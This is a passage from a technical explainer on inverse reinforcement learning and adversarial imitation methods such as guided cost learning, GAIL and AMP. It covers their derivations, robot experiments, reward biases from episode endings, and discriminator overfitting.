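The first line takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes and applies the exponential only to the agent's choices. In the example, the probability of the shortcut falls to about 1 in 10²². When outcomes are certain, the two versions agree. The gradient is still the expert's features minus the expected ones. This is also the model of a noisy expert that Cao and colleagues analysed, so shaping can still change the reward without changing the behaviour.

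The 2010 paper tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five short, imperfect demonstrations of hovering. No cost function made these flights optimal, and maximum margin planning learned a poor controller. The maximum causal entropy controller had a lower true cost than the demonstrations. Because the model treats some of the expert's behaviour as error, an agent that optimises the learned reward can avoid those errors.

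### What the method takes for granted

The two passes require known dynamics. A road map supplies them almost for free, but a robot handling unfamiliar objects has nothing like it.

The features must also cover what the expert cares about. Ziebart and colleagues left out the time of day and the weather, and planned to add them later. Without the time of day, the model treats a driver's sensible habit of avoiding a road only at rush hour as noise. However, the short list of features removes much of the ambiguity in the reward, because a shaping term can require a separate value for every road segment, and 22 weights usually can't express that. This works only if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

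The third assumption is that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward the driver loses by making it. A route whose total reward is 1.39 lower than another's must be a quarter as likely, whether the trip is long or short. If people make mistakes in some other pattern, the learned reward will include that pattern as if it were a preference.

### Estimating the normalising constant

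Every change to the weights changes the expected features, so the learner must solve a planning problem before each update. The two passes are impossible for a robot with continuous states and unknown dynamics. The obvious substitute is to train a new policy by reinforcement learning after every update, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has the same problem because it trains a policy in every round.

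Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the normalising constant from a sample of trajectories instead. If the learner draws M trajectories from a distribution q, then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j exp(R(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)

Dividing by q corrects for sampling some trajectories more often than others. In the two-route example, let the rewards be log 4 for the highway and 0 for the back streets, so that Z = 4 + 1 = 5. If q gives each route probability 0.5, each sample contributes 4/0.5 = 8 or 1/0.5 = 2, and the average approaches 5. If q gives the highway probability 0.01, nearly every sample contributes 1.01, and the estimate stays near 1 until a highway trip is sampled and contributes 400. The best q is the driver's 80/20 split, because every sample then contributes exactly 5 (4/0.8 = 1/0.2 = 5).

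So the best distribution to sample from is the one the learner is trying to find. Finn and colleagues approach it gradually. The robot runs its current policy, and the algorithm adds the new trajectories to the sample, updates the reward using the whole sample, and improves the policy a little under the new reward. The policy never has to be optimal, because dividing by q corrects for the difference.

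This made it practical to replace hand-picked features with a neural network. A network can fit almost anything, so Finn and colleagues added penalties favouring rewards that change smoothly over time and rise steadily as a demonstration approaches its goal. They also had to include the demonstrations in the sample, because otherwise the objective often became unbounded.

The researchers tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a dish rack. With a reward the researchers had written by hand, the robot was so rough that it cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, while an earlier method that samples from a fixed distribution never did. When the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another, guided cost learning succeeded 85% of the time and the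 earlier method 10%.

These figures are for the policy that the robot learned along with the reward. When the researchers kept only the reward and trained a new policy on it, the robot still succeeded at the dish task every time, but its success rate at pouring fell to 34%. The learned reward was accurate only near the trajectories the robot had tried. Finn and colleagues suggest that in such cases one can keep the policy and discard the reward, which is enough to copy the expert but leaves no reward to transfer to new settings.

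### Doing without the loop

Later methods also alternate between short steps on the reward and on the policy. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) describes ML-IRL, a 2022 method that takes several steps of policy training per reward update instead of training the policy fully each time. Two recent methods start from a cloned policy and do not alternate.

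*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the simplest reward that Cao and colleagues' formula allows, which is log π(a | s) without shaping. For the two-route driver, this reward is −0.22 for the highway and −1.61 for the back streets, again a difference of 1.39. A learner can therefore get a reward by cloning the expert's policy and taking its logarithm, and that reward is enough in the original environment.

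For new dynamics, the learner must also choose among the shaped versions of this reward, which requires outside knowledge, such as that doing nothing has a reward of 0. Given such a fact, a series of ordinary regressions can solve the remaining linear equation. In a simulation with 200 trajectories, in which the expert rarely took the action with the known reward, the mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for an older method that relies on examples of that action. The approach is weakest when the expert is almost deterministic, because small errors in a tiny probability become large errors in its logarithm.

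*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion policy, a kind of clone that produces an action by refining random noise step by step. The policy learns the direction in which a small change would make any given action more like the expert's. For a maximum entropy expert, Q(s, a) also rises fastest in that direction, so the learner can reconstruct Q from it, except for an unknown constant in each state.

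These constants are another instance of the shaping ambiguity. Chen and colleagues choose these constants by preferring small rewards and setting the value to zero in states where the task has ended. They then subtract the discounted value of the next state from Q to get the reward.

On six maze and robot-manipulation tasks, this took between 0.4 and 1.9 hours, including training the diffusion policy. The fastest competitor on each task took 1.7 to 3.2 times as long. ML-IRL was the slowest of the nine methods on every task, at 9.5 to 18.5 hours, so short alternating steps don't guarantee a fast result. The loop-free method's rewards also had the highest average correlation with the true reward, 0.77 against 0.69 for the runner-up. The method produces only a reward, and training an agent on it is a separate step. The results got worse when Chen and colleagues cut the demonstrations to a half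 or a quarter, because the method learns Q from actions close to the expert's and had fewer of them to learn from.

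## GAIL: matching the expert by training against a classifier

The almond-pouring robot showed that a learned policy can work well even when the reward learned with it does not. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning, and found a way to aim for that policy directly.

### From a penalty on costs to a measure of mismatch

They start from maximum causal entropy IRL, written with costs (negative rewards). IRL chooses the cost function c that maximises

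−ψ(c) + min_π [−H(π) + E_π[c]] − E_πE[c]

Here E_π[c] is a policy's expected total cost, with later steps discounted, and H(π) measures the randomness of its actions. The middle term is the lowest total any policy can reach if randomness counts in its favour. IRL therefore looks for costs under which the expert does well and other policies do badly. The function ψ penalises cost functions to keep the learner from fitting a small set of recordings too closely. It can be any convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) function. Reinforcement learning then takes the chosen c and finds the policy that minimises −H(π) + E_π[c].

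A policy's expected cost is the sum of its occupancy measure times the cost of each pair, so both steps work on the same expression:

−H(π) + Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c)

IRL chooses c to make this as large as possible, and reinforcement learning chooses π to make it as small as possible. The order of two such choices usually matters. Here it doesn't, because the expression is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the costs. One can therefore fix a policy first and ask how large the last two terms can get:

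ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max_c [Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c)]

Mathematicians call ψ* the convex conjugate of ψ. IRL followed by reinforcement learning thus produces the policy that minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

The costs no longer appear, so the problem is now to find a fairly random policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The choice of ψ determines how closeness is measured.

### Exact matching and feature matching

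Suppose there is no penalty (ψ = 0) and the corridor robot sometimes presses left in cell 3, which the expert never does. Raising the cost of that state-action pair increases the mismatch term without limit. The same is true for any policy whose occupancy measure differs from the expert's, so the learner has to match the expert's measure exactly.

In this case, IRL can also be seen as the dual of matching occupancy measures. Finding the most random policy with the expert's occupancy measure is an optimisation problem with one constraint per state-action pair. The costs are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints, which act as penalties for violating them, and finding the right multipliers is called the dual problem. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues fits this description, because each update of its weights raises the cost of whatever the model does more often than the drivers.

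Exact matching is impractical with real recordings. Hopper's state consists of 11 continuous numbers, and four short trajectories cover only about 200 points in that space. The measured occupancy is zero everywhere else, so the learner would have to avoid every state missing from the recordings, including states the expert would have visited if more had been recorded. Exact matching would also require one constraint for every state-action pair.

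Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is at the other extreme. Its ψ is zero for costs that are weighted sums of a few chosen features and infinite for all others. If the weight vector has length at most 1, ψ* is the distance between the learner's average features and the expert's. This is easy to compute in large environments, and Ho and earlier collaborators had already used it to train neural network policies. But policies with the same average features can behave quite differently, as the driver's 11 minutes showed, so matching features guarantees little unless they can express the expert's true cost.

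### A penalty that turns into a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a ψ that allows almost any cost function but can still cope with limited data. They chose

ψ_GA(c) = E_πE[−c − log(1 − e^c)]

for cost functions that are negative everywhere, and infinity for all others. The expectation runs over the expert's state-action pairs. The penalty is lowest when those pairs have a cost of about −0.69, and it rises steeply as their cost approaches zero, the upper limit. Cost functions that treat the expert's behaviour as bad therefore carry a heavy penalty, and nobody has to choose features.

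The formula looks arbitrary until one writes the cost as c = log(1 − D), where D is a number between 0 and 1. For a single state-action pair, the expression inside ψ* then becomes

(ρ_π − ρ_E) log(1 − D) + ρ_E log(1 − D) + ρ_E log D = ρ_π log(1 − D) + ρ_E log D

Summing over all pairs gives

ψ*_GA(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max_D { E_πE[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)] }

This is the standard objective for training a binary classifier. D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. Training raises D on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's. Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that a pair came from the learner, so their cost log D is log(1 − D) here.

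The best possible discriminator has a simple formula, which Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, use to compare several imitation methods:

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

Substituting the optimal classifier into the objective gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a constant. This divergence compares each measure with their average. It is zero only if the two are identical, and it has a finite maximum even if they do not overlap. A learner that visits a state missing from the demonstrations therefore receives a limited penalty, whereas exact matching would rule the state out.

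The Jensen-Shannon formula alone doesn't reward the learner for coming close to the expert, because a classifier with unlimited capacity could still memorise the 200 recorded Hopper pairs and reject everything else. In practice the discriminator is a neural network of modest size, which tends to give similar pairs similar values, so the learner earns reward for pairs close to the expert's.

### The training loop

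Ho and Ermon borrowed the procedure from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. In GAIL, the policy takes the place of the image generator. Training starts with a random policy and repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and record the state-action pairs it produces, 50,000 per round in the robot tasks.
2. Change the discriminator slightly, so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the new ones.
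3. Give the learner a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)) for each of its pairs, and improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning.

GAIL updates the policy with trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much the action probabilities can change in one round, because the estimates are noisy. The update takes all later rewards into account, so the policy also learns to return to the expert's usual states after a mistake.

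Finn and colleagues' guided cost learning alternates in the same way, although they derived it differently. It fits simple local models of the dynamics during training, which GAIL does not need. These models reduce the practice needed, but the method works only where they are good enough.

### A reward that depends on the learner

For example, the expert and the learner might visit a state equally often, with the expert always taking action A and the learner choosing A or B with equal probability. The best discriminator then has D(A) = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3, so the reward for A is −log(1 − D(A)) = −log(1/3), or 1.10. The expert never takes B, so D(B) = 0 and the reward for B is 0. The learner therefore starts to take A more often, and the discriminator adjusts in response.

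| Learner's probability of A | D(A) | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 | no data |

The expert's behaviour is the same in every row, but the reward for copying it falls from 2.40 to 0.69 as the learner improves. The reward reflects how much more often the expert takes A than the current learner does, not how good A is. In the last row, neither the expert nor the learner takes B, so the formula gives 0/0, and the network's output for B depends on its earlier training and how it generalises.

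The final discriminator doesn't rank the expert's own choices either. For the driver who chooses the highway 80% of the time and the back streets 20%, maximum entropy IRL gives the highway a reward 1.39 higher. Once a GAIL learner also drives 80/20, D is 1/2 for both routes, so both have a reward of 0.69. Training a new learner on that final reward would not teach it to prefer the highway.

This is consistent with the derivation from IRL because the size of the preference depends on the weight given to randomness. Ho and Ermon multiply H(π) by a factor λ, which they set to zero in nearly all their experiments. With λ = 0.001, a preference would remain in principle, but the two routes' rewards would differ at the end by only λ log 4, or about 0.0014, which would be hard to detect in a neural network's output.

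The reward −log(1 − D) is also never negative, so a learner can collect more of it just by making a run last longer.

### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on three classic control problems (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, and mountain car) and six simulated robots. They cut the expert's recordings into trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs. They compared GAIL with BC and with two versions of feature matching that had the same amount of interaction with the environment as GAIL. All policies used the same network architecture.

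The table gives the scores for the smallest dataset on each of five robots. "Feature matching" is the version based on Abbeel and Ng's costs.

| Robot | Expert trajectories | BC | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker2d | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
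| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

With scores rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1, GAIL scored at least 0.7 in almost every case. On Humanoid it matched the expert with 80, 160 or 240 trajectories, while BC stayed below 0.6 even with 240. Both versions of feature matching scored worse than random actions on Ant, as one would expect if the features couldn't describe the expert's behavior.

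GAIL did not always outperform the other methods. With four trajectories, one version of feature matching did as well as GAIL on Hopper, and the other slightly beat it on Walker2d. On the pole-balancing task, every method except behavioral cloning got essentially perfect scores from a single trajectory.

GAIL did badly on Reacher, the two-joint arm. With four trajectories it averaged −67, worse than random actions (−43), BC (−11) and the expert (−4). Setting λ to 0.001 improved GAIL's score to −32, still far below BC's. The two methods were about equal with 11 trajectories, and BC was ahead again with 18. These scores are averages over seven training runs, unlike those in the table.

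GAIL needed a lot of practice even on Reacher, where it used 10 million state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon suggested reducing this by starting from a cloned policy instead of a random one.

Ghasemipour and colleagues investigated why methods like GAIL need so few demonstrations compared with BC. Either of two differences could explain it. First, BC compares only actions, in states from the expert's recordings, whereas GAIL also compares how often the policy and the expert visit each state. Second, BC's loss heavily penalises a policy for missing anything the expert did, while GAIL's penalises it less for copying only part of the expert's behaviour.

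The researchers separated the effect of matching states from the effect of the penalty by building an adversarial method that matches the whole occupancy measure but penalises mismatch in the same way as BC. On HalfCheetah with four subsampled trajectories, this method scored 7,924, a related method with the opposite kind of penalty scored 8,043, and BC scored −62. The pattern was similar on three other robots, so matching states seems to account for most of the gain over BC. DAgger, which can query the expert during training, got similar scores from the same amount of expert data.

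### Assumptions

GAIL assumes that the expert's behaviour is worth copying as it is. The expert need not be optimal or pursue any reward, but a learner that matches the expert perfectly also makes the same mistakes, equally often. The demonstrations must reflect how often the expert does each thing, because too many examples of one behaviour would train the learner to do it too often.

The original method needs the expert's recorded actions as well as states. The learner must also be able to reproduce the expert's behaviour, which may be impossible if its body or environment differs from the expert's. Finally, training requires an environment where millions of poor attempts do no harm.

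The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, and its equivalence result applies to the optimal policy and costs. But the algorithm updates neural networks in small steps, which are not guaranteed to converge.

### Motion style for legged robots

Recordings of people or animals moving usually show poses but not muscle forces or motor commands, and the recorded body differs from the robot's. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) adapted GAIL to such data in *AMP* (adversarial motion priors) to animate characters in a physics simulator. The discriminator in AMP receives the change from one state to the next, without the action.

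AMP also adds a second reward, which a person writes:

r = w_task · r_task + w_style · r_style

The task reward covers goals that are easy to specify, such as walking towards a target at a certain speed. Qualities such as moving like a person are hard to specify, so the discriminator provides a style reward for them. Demonstrations play a smaller role here than in the original GAIL because somebody has to define the goal, but the character can perform tasks that no recording shows. The system trained a humanoid, a dog and a Tyrannosaurus rex.

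Peng and colleagues made several changes to stabilise training. An ordinary classifier that separates the two sets easily gives outputs close to 0 or 1 and hardly responds to small improvements. They replaced it with one that produces a score d, trained to be 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the learner's, and used the reward

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²)

The best possible discriminator outputs 2D − 1, so this reward also depends on the learner. In the example with actions A and B, the reward for A is 0.89 when the learner takes it half the time and 0.75 when the learner always takes it. Another addition, which they found crucial, penalises steep changes in the discriminator's output around the recorded motions, because these can push the policy past the target. The discriminator also trains on older attempts by the policy to avoid overfitting to the latest batch.

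Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) took AMP from animation to a real robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd to train an A1, a four-legged robot, to follow speed commands. For comparison, they trained one policy with only the task reward and another with a hand-written style reward of 13 terms, such as penalties for high torques and collisions.

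The policy trained with only the task reward followed the speed commands most accurately in simulation, but it did so by vibrating the robot's feet violently against the ground, and the researchers considered it too dangerous to run on the real robot. Its cost of transport, a measure of the energy needed to move a given weight a given distance, was between 5.2 and 14.0, depending on speed. The hand-written style reward lowered this to between 1.37 and 1.54, and the reward learned from the dog lowered it to between 0.93 and 1.12. With the learned reward, the robot also changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, much as a dog would.

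Training took 4 billion simulated steps, 160 times as many as Ho and Ermon used for Hopper. By then, a single graphics processor could simulate thousands of robots at once, and the run took 16 hours.

### Freezing the discriminator

If a discriminator's output is meaningful only in relation to the policy it trained against, it should fail as a reward for a new policy. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, including Peng, 2025) tested this with simulated characters. The researchers trained a policy and a discriminator with AMP, froze the discriminator, and used it to train a new policy on the same task. The character had to walk to a target in one of 12 styles, such as "Zombie" or "AeroPlane" (arms stretched out). A separate classifier judged whether the motion matched the intended style.

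The intended style was recognised 96% of the time on average with normal AMP, but only 21% with the frozen discriminator. For the "AeroPlane" style, recognition fell from 98% to zero, although the character reached its targets just as well as before. The frozen discriminator became less accurate as training went on, so the new policy was finding unnatural movements that the discriminator classified as real. A discriminator that keeps training would learn to reject them.

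SMP, the alternative that Mu and colleagues propose, uses a fixed reward. They train a diffusion model to remove random noise from recorded motions. To score the learner's motion, they add noise to it and measure the model's error in predicting that noise. The error is small for motions like the recorded ones, and a smaller error gives a higher reward. This resembles RED, whose fixed reward also comes from a network's error.

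SMP matched normal AMP's average of 96% on the 12 styles, using one model for all of them and without training the reward further. On a dodgeball task with only running motions as data, it scored 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.23 for AMP. But it was slower, taking 11.5 hours for one of the walking policies, compared with 6.2 for AMP. SMP policies also ran on a Unitree G1, a real humanoid robot. So the unstable reward is a weakness of training against a classifier, and other ways of learning from the same motion data can avoid it.

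### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

AMP is nevertheless widely used. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes motion priors as central to humanoid control based on reinforcement learning. The reward is still usually a weighted sum of a task reward and a style reward, as in *DAMP* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk.

The learned style reward rarely replaces all the hand-written terms. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) describes a humanoid robot whose decorative shells restrict its movement. Its training combines AMP with terms that protect the shells, soften foot impacts and prevent jerky motion. Human motion data can't teach the robot to protect its shells because the people recorded weren't wearing them. Removing groups of terms showed that each group was important.

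With a large collection of motions, the policy may produce a natural movement that doesn't suit the situation, because an ordinary AMP discriminator checks only whether a movement looks natural. The policy may also settle on a few movements that fool the discriminator and ignore the rest of the data. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) call this mode collapse in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*. *T-GMP* (2026) describes distinct walking styles merging into one during training.

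Many recent systems deal with this by dividing up the discriminator's job:

- *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses one discriminator for walking and another for getting up after a fall.
- *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) makes the same split within a single policy, and gives the walking and running discriminator the commanded speed as an extra input.
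- *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) has 90 clips of people dodging and trains a separate discriminator for each of four directions.
- *T-GMP* supplies the discriminator with a map of the terrain.

These divisions require somebody to decide which motions belong to which situation. The method of Mo and colleagues instead learns this during training, by giving more weight to recorded motions that resemble what has recently worked well in a similar situation. It achieved higher task scores than plain AMP on all five simulated tasks, and on four of them the policy needed less training to reach a given level of performance.

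The discriminator's inputs also matter. Poses and joint speeds show what a movement looks like, but not whether the robot would survive a push. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the discriminator on the robot's centre-of-mass motion, its momentum and the forces at its feet. The reference data came from an optimisation program rather than from people. Compared with AMP, the strongest other method they tested, their robot could take a 16.7% stronger push before its success rate fell to 80%, and it recovered in about half the time.

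Roboticists have long used an alternative to training against a classifier, which is to reward the robot for following a recording frame by frame. Li and colleagues recommend choosing between the two based on the task. Following a recording gives a clear reward at every step and reproduces fine detail, but makes it hard for the robot to depart from the recording when the task requires it. A classifier allows more freedom and works better with large, unsorted collections of recordings, but its reward can be almost uninformative early in training, when the robot is so clumsy that the classifier labels everything it does as non-expert. They consider this a particular risk on rough ground. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) replaces the classifier with a measure of how far the learner's motions would have to shift to match the recorded ones, which gives a more graded signal, though the reward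 must still be updated as the policy changes.

The need for practice also remains. *MimicKit* (2025), a code library that includes AMP's successors, mainly uses a reinforcement learning algorithm that it describes as notoriously sample-inefficient, and relies on fast simulators to compensate.

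## How the classifier's reward misleads: episode endings and irrelevant details

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it favours long runs. This helps if the task is to stay upright, but not if the task is to finish something and stop. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this bias can make a learner fail despite hundreds of demonstrations, or do fairly well without any.

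### Why a learner may avoid finishing

Suppose the expert finishes a task in 10 steps. A learner that copies the expert perfectly has D = 0.5 throughout, so it gets a reward of 0.69 per step, or 6.9 in total. A learner that wanders near the expert's route for 100 steps might get only 0.5 per step, but its total is 50. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the wandering learner gets 31.7 and the perfect copier gets 6.6.

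Some versions of GAIL use the reward log D instead, which is never positive. The perfect copy now gets −0.69 per step, or −6.9 in total. A learner that breaks the equipment and ends the run after two steps gets a higher total, −4.6, even if D is only 0.1 at both steps. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the preference for long runs survival bias and the preference for short ones termination bias.

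A better discriminator does not solve the problem. In an example by Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing. The best possible discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 0 for going back and 1.10 for the final step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the direct route.

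Jena and colleagues considered an ideal discriminator that gives a reward R for the expert's action and nothing for any other. An agent one step from the goal earns R once if it finishes, but about 50R if it alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one. They showed that looping can beat finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.62, and most researchers use values close to 1.

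This fault comes from the implementation. In Ho and Ermon's theory, runs never end. A task with an ending fits the theory if the agent then enters an absorbing state and stays there forever. That state must count towards the occupancy measure like any other. But most code stops when the task ends, which amounts to giving the absorbing state a reward of zero. Zero is the lowest possible reward under −log(1 − D) and the highest under log D.

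### A third of the expert's score without demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well a policy could score from the bias alone. They fixed D at 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the learner got a reward of 0.69 at every step. They then trained a policy for Hopper, where a run ends when the robot falls. The policy scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than BC's, although it had learned nothing from the expert.

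Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid also end a run when the robot falls, so some of GAIL's success on these robots may come from the sign of its reward. The sign can't explain all of GAIL's success, because HalfCheetah runs have a fixed length and GAIL matched the expert there too. Orsini and colleagues found that −log(1 − D) did much better than other rewards on tasks with runs of varying length, but this advantage disappeared once they handled the absorbing state properly.

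On other tasks, the same bias prevents learning. Kostrikov and colleagues had people use a virtual-reality headset to control a simulated Kuka robot arm, which had to reach one of three blocks quickly or push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations and the reward −log(1 − D), the learner failed completely.

### Giving the absorbing state a reward

To fix this, they include the absorbing state in the training data and add one number to every state, 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert's runs end. If the expert finishes a task and the learner doesn't, D is high in the absorbing state, so the learner gains by finishing. If the learner falls and the expert doesn't, D is low there, so the learner loses its future reward by falling.

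In the 10-step example, suppose the absorbing state also gives 0.69 per step. With γ = 0.99, the perfect copy now earns 69 in total. The wanderer earns 57 if it finishes after 100 steps, and less if it never does. With this change, the Kuka arm quickly learned its tasks from the human demonstrations.

The repair requires knowing why each expert run ended. A Hopper expert that is still hopping at the 1,000-step time limit has not reached an absorbing state, but its recording stops just as it would if the robot had fallen. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that this information is easy to get on the standard benchmarks. Someone who has only the recordings may not be able to tell why each run ended.

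A person decided that a Hopper run should end when the robot falls, and that decision carries information about the task. Absorbing states let all algorithms use this information equally but don't remove it, which is still a problem for anyone comparing algorithms. According to the documentation of the code library `imitation`, a learner can solve pole balancing and mountain car just by getting the sign of the reward right. The library therefore blocks GAIL training by default on tasks whose runs vary in length. Wang and colleagues disabled early endings in one of their tests of RED, a simulated lunar landing.

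### Rewards that can be positive or negative

Jena and colleagues proposed the simpler change of using the reward log D − log(1 − D). They call it neutral because it is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when D is below. If the ideal discriminator gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other, the learner loses more reward on each detour than it gains by returning, so looping never increases its total reward.

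They tested it in five small grid worlds, using 1,000 expert runs of about 10 steps each. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and open a door. The other three can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors and ends when the agent opens any of them, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the run. In DistShift, touching lava ends the run. The table shows the share of test runs in which the agent succeeded.

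| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the reward −log(1 − D), the agents almost always kept going until time ran out. Agents given a constant penalty solved Empty every time, since reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalty.

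The learned absorbing reward did badly on GoToDoor, where its 26% is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to every door leading to the same absorbing state. Most of the return comes from that state, so picking the wrong door makes little difference. However, they tested their own version of the method, which doesn't reuse past experience as the original does. Each figure comes from only three trained policies, so the gap between 97% and 93% means little.

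The neutral reward can still be biased in practice. Early in training, the discriminator easily identifies the learner's clumsy attempts, so nearly all rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that learners then often end runs early to avoid further penalties. Blondé and colleagues got by far the best results on MuJoCo robots with −log(1 − D), even with absorbing states in the data. The gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, as expected if survival bias was still helping on the other robots.

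Newer methods also have to handle episode endings. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) write in *LS-IQ* that methods that learn long-term values directly, without a separate reward, often mishandle absorbing states. Their corrected method had its clearest advantage on tasks with such states. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ to train drones that navigate by camera. It gives the absorbing state the highest allowed reward when the expert reaches it and the lowest when the learner does.

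### Reusing old practice

Discriminator-Actor-Critic also needs less practice than the original GAIL, which uses each batch of practice for one round of updates and then discards it. Kostrikov and colleagues store every step and train both the policy and the discriminator on random samples from this store, which is called off-policy learning. When they reuse a step, they recalculate its reward with the latest discriminator. Off-policy learning cut the practice needed by a factor of 10 on average.

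The change departs from GAIL's theory, because the discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies. In principle, giving more weight to stored pairs that the current policy is likely to produce would correct this. But these weights are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that the method worked well without them.

### Overfitting and the gradient penalty

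A discriminator overfits when it memorises the recorded pairs and rejects everything else. The learner then gets almost no reward for anything it does, so it has no indication of how to improve. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) addresses this by limiting how much information about its input the discriminator can use.

The reward can also fluctuate while the learner's behaviour stays the same. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes a test of AMP, the version of GAIL for character motion, in which the researchers paused the policy's training but continued the discriminator's. The rewards still varied widely. NEAR avoids training against a classifier.

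Blondé and colleagues explain why overfitting is worse in off-policy learning. The learner estimates the long-term value of an action by adding the immediate reward to its own estimate of future rewards. A narrow peak in the reward therefore creates a peak in the estimated values, and the policy overfits to that peak as well. The original GAIL adds up rewards along whole runs, so a single peak has less influence.

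The usual remedy is a gradient penalty, an extra term in the discriminator's loss:

λ · E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²]

Here ∇D measures how steeply D changes when the state or action changes slightly, k is the desired steepness, often 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The average usually runs over random points on straight lines between the expert's pairs and the learner's. With a steepness of 1, D can change by at most about 0.1 between a recorded pair and another pair 0.1 away, while with a steepness of 10 it can drop from 1 to 0 over the same distance. The penalty therefore makes the discriminator give partial credit to pairs close to the expert's.

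Blondé and colleagues' off-policy learner collected hardly any reward on MuJoCo robots without the penalty, but came close to the expert with it. The original, on-policy GAIL reached its best scores either way. It learned faster without the penalty on Ant and HalfCheetah, and faster with it on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. Blondé and colleagues call the penalty necessary for off-policy learning in their setting, but Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the four easier robots without any such measure. Overfitting comes from finite data, and the way off-policy learning estimates values makes it more harmful.

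### Memorising the wrong blocks

A discriminator can also pick up on details irrelevant to the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red block. They recorded 100 demonstrations by people controlling the arm remotely. The discriminator judged single moments from camera images and sensor readings, but not actions. Each test run lasted 200 steps and scored one point for every step in which the task was solved.

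Their strongest version of GAIL scored about 165 on this task. When they added a blue and a green block, which the robot could ignore, the score fell to about 30. BC did about as well as before. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations and could identify the expert from that alone.

This happens because the learner improves. At first, the discriminator can tell the expert from the learner by whether the red block goes up. Once the learner can lift the block too, only irrelevant differences remain, such as the starting positions of the other blocks, which the learner can't control. The reward then comes to depend on these differences.

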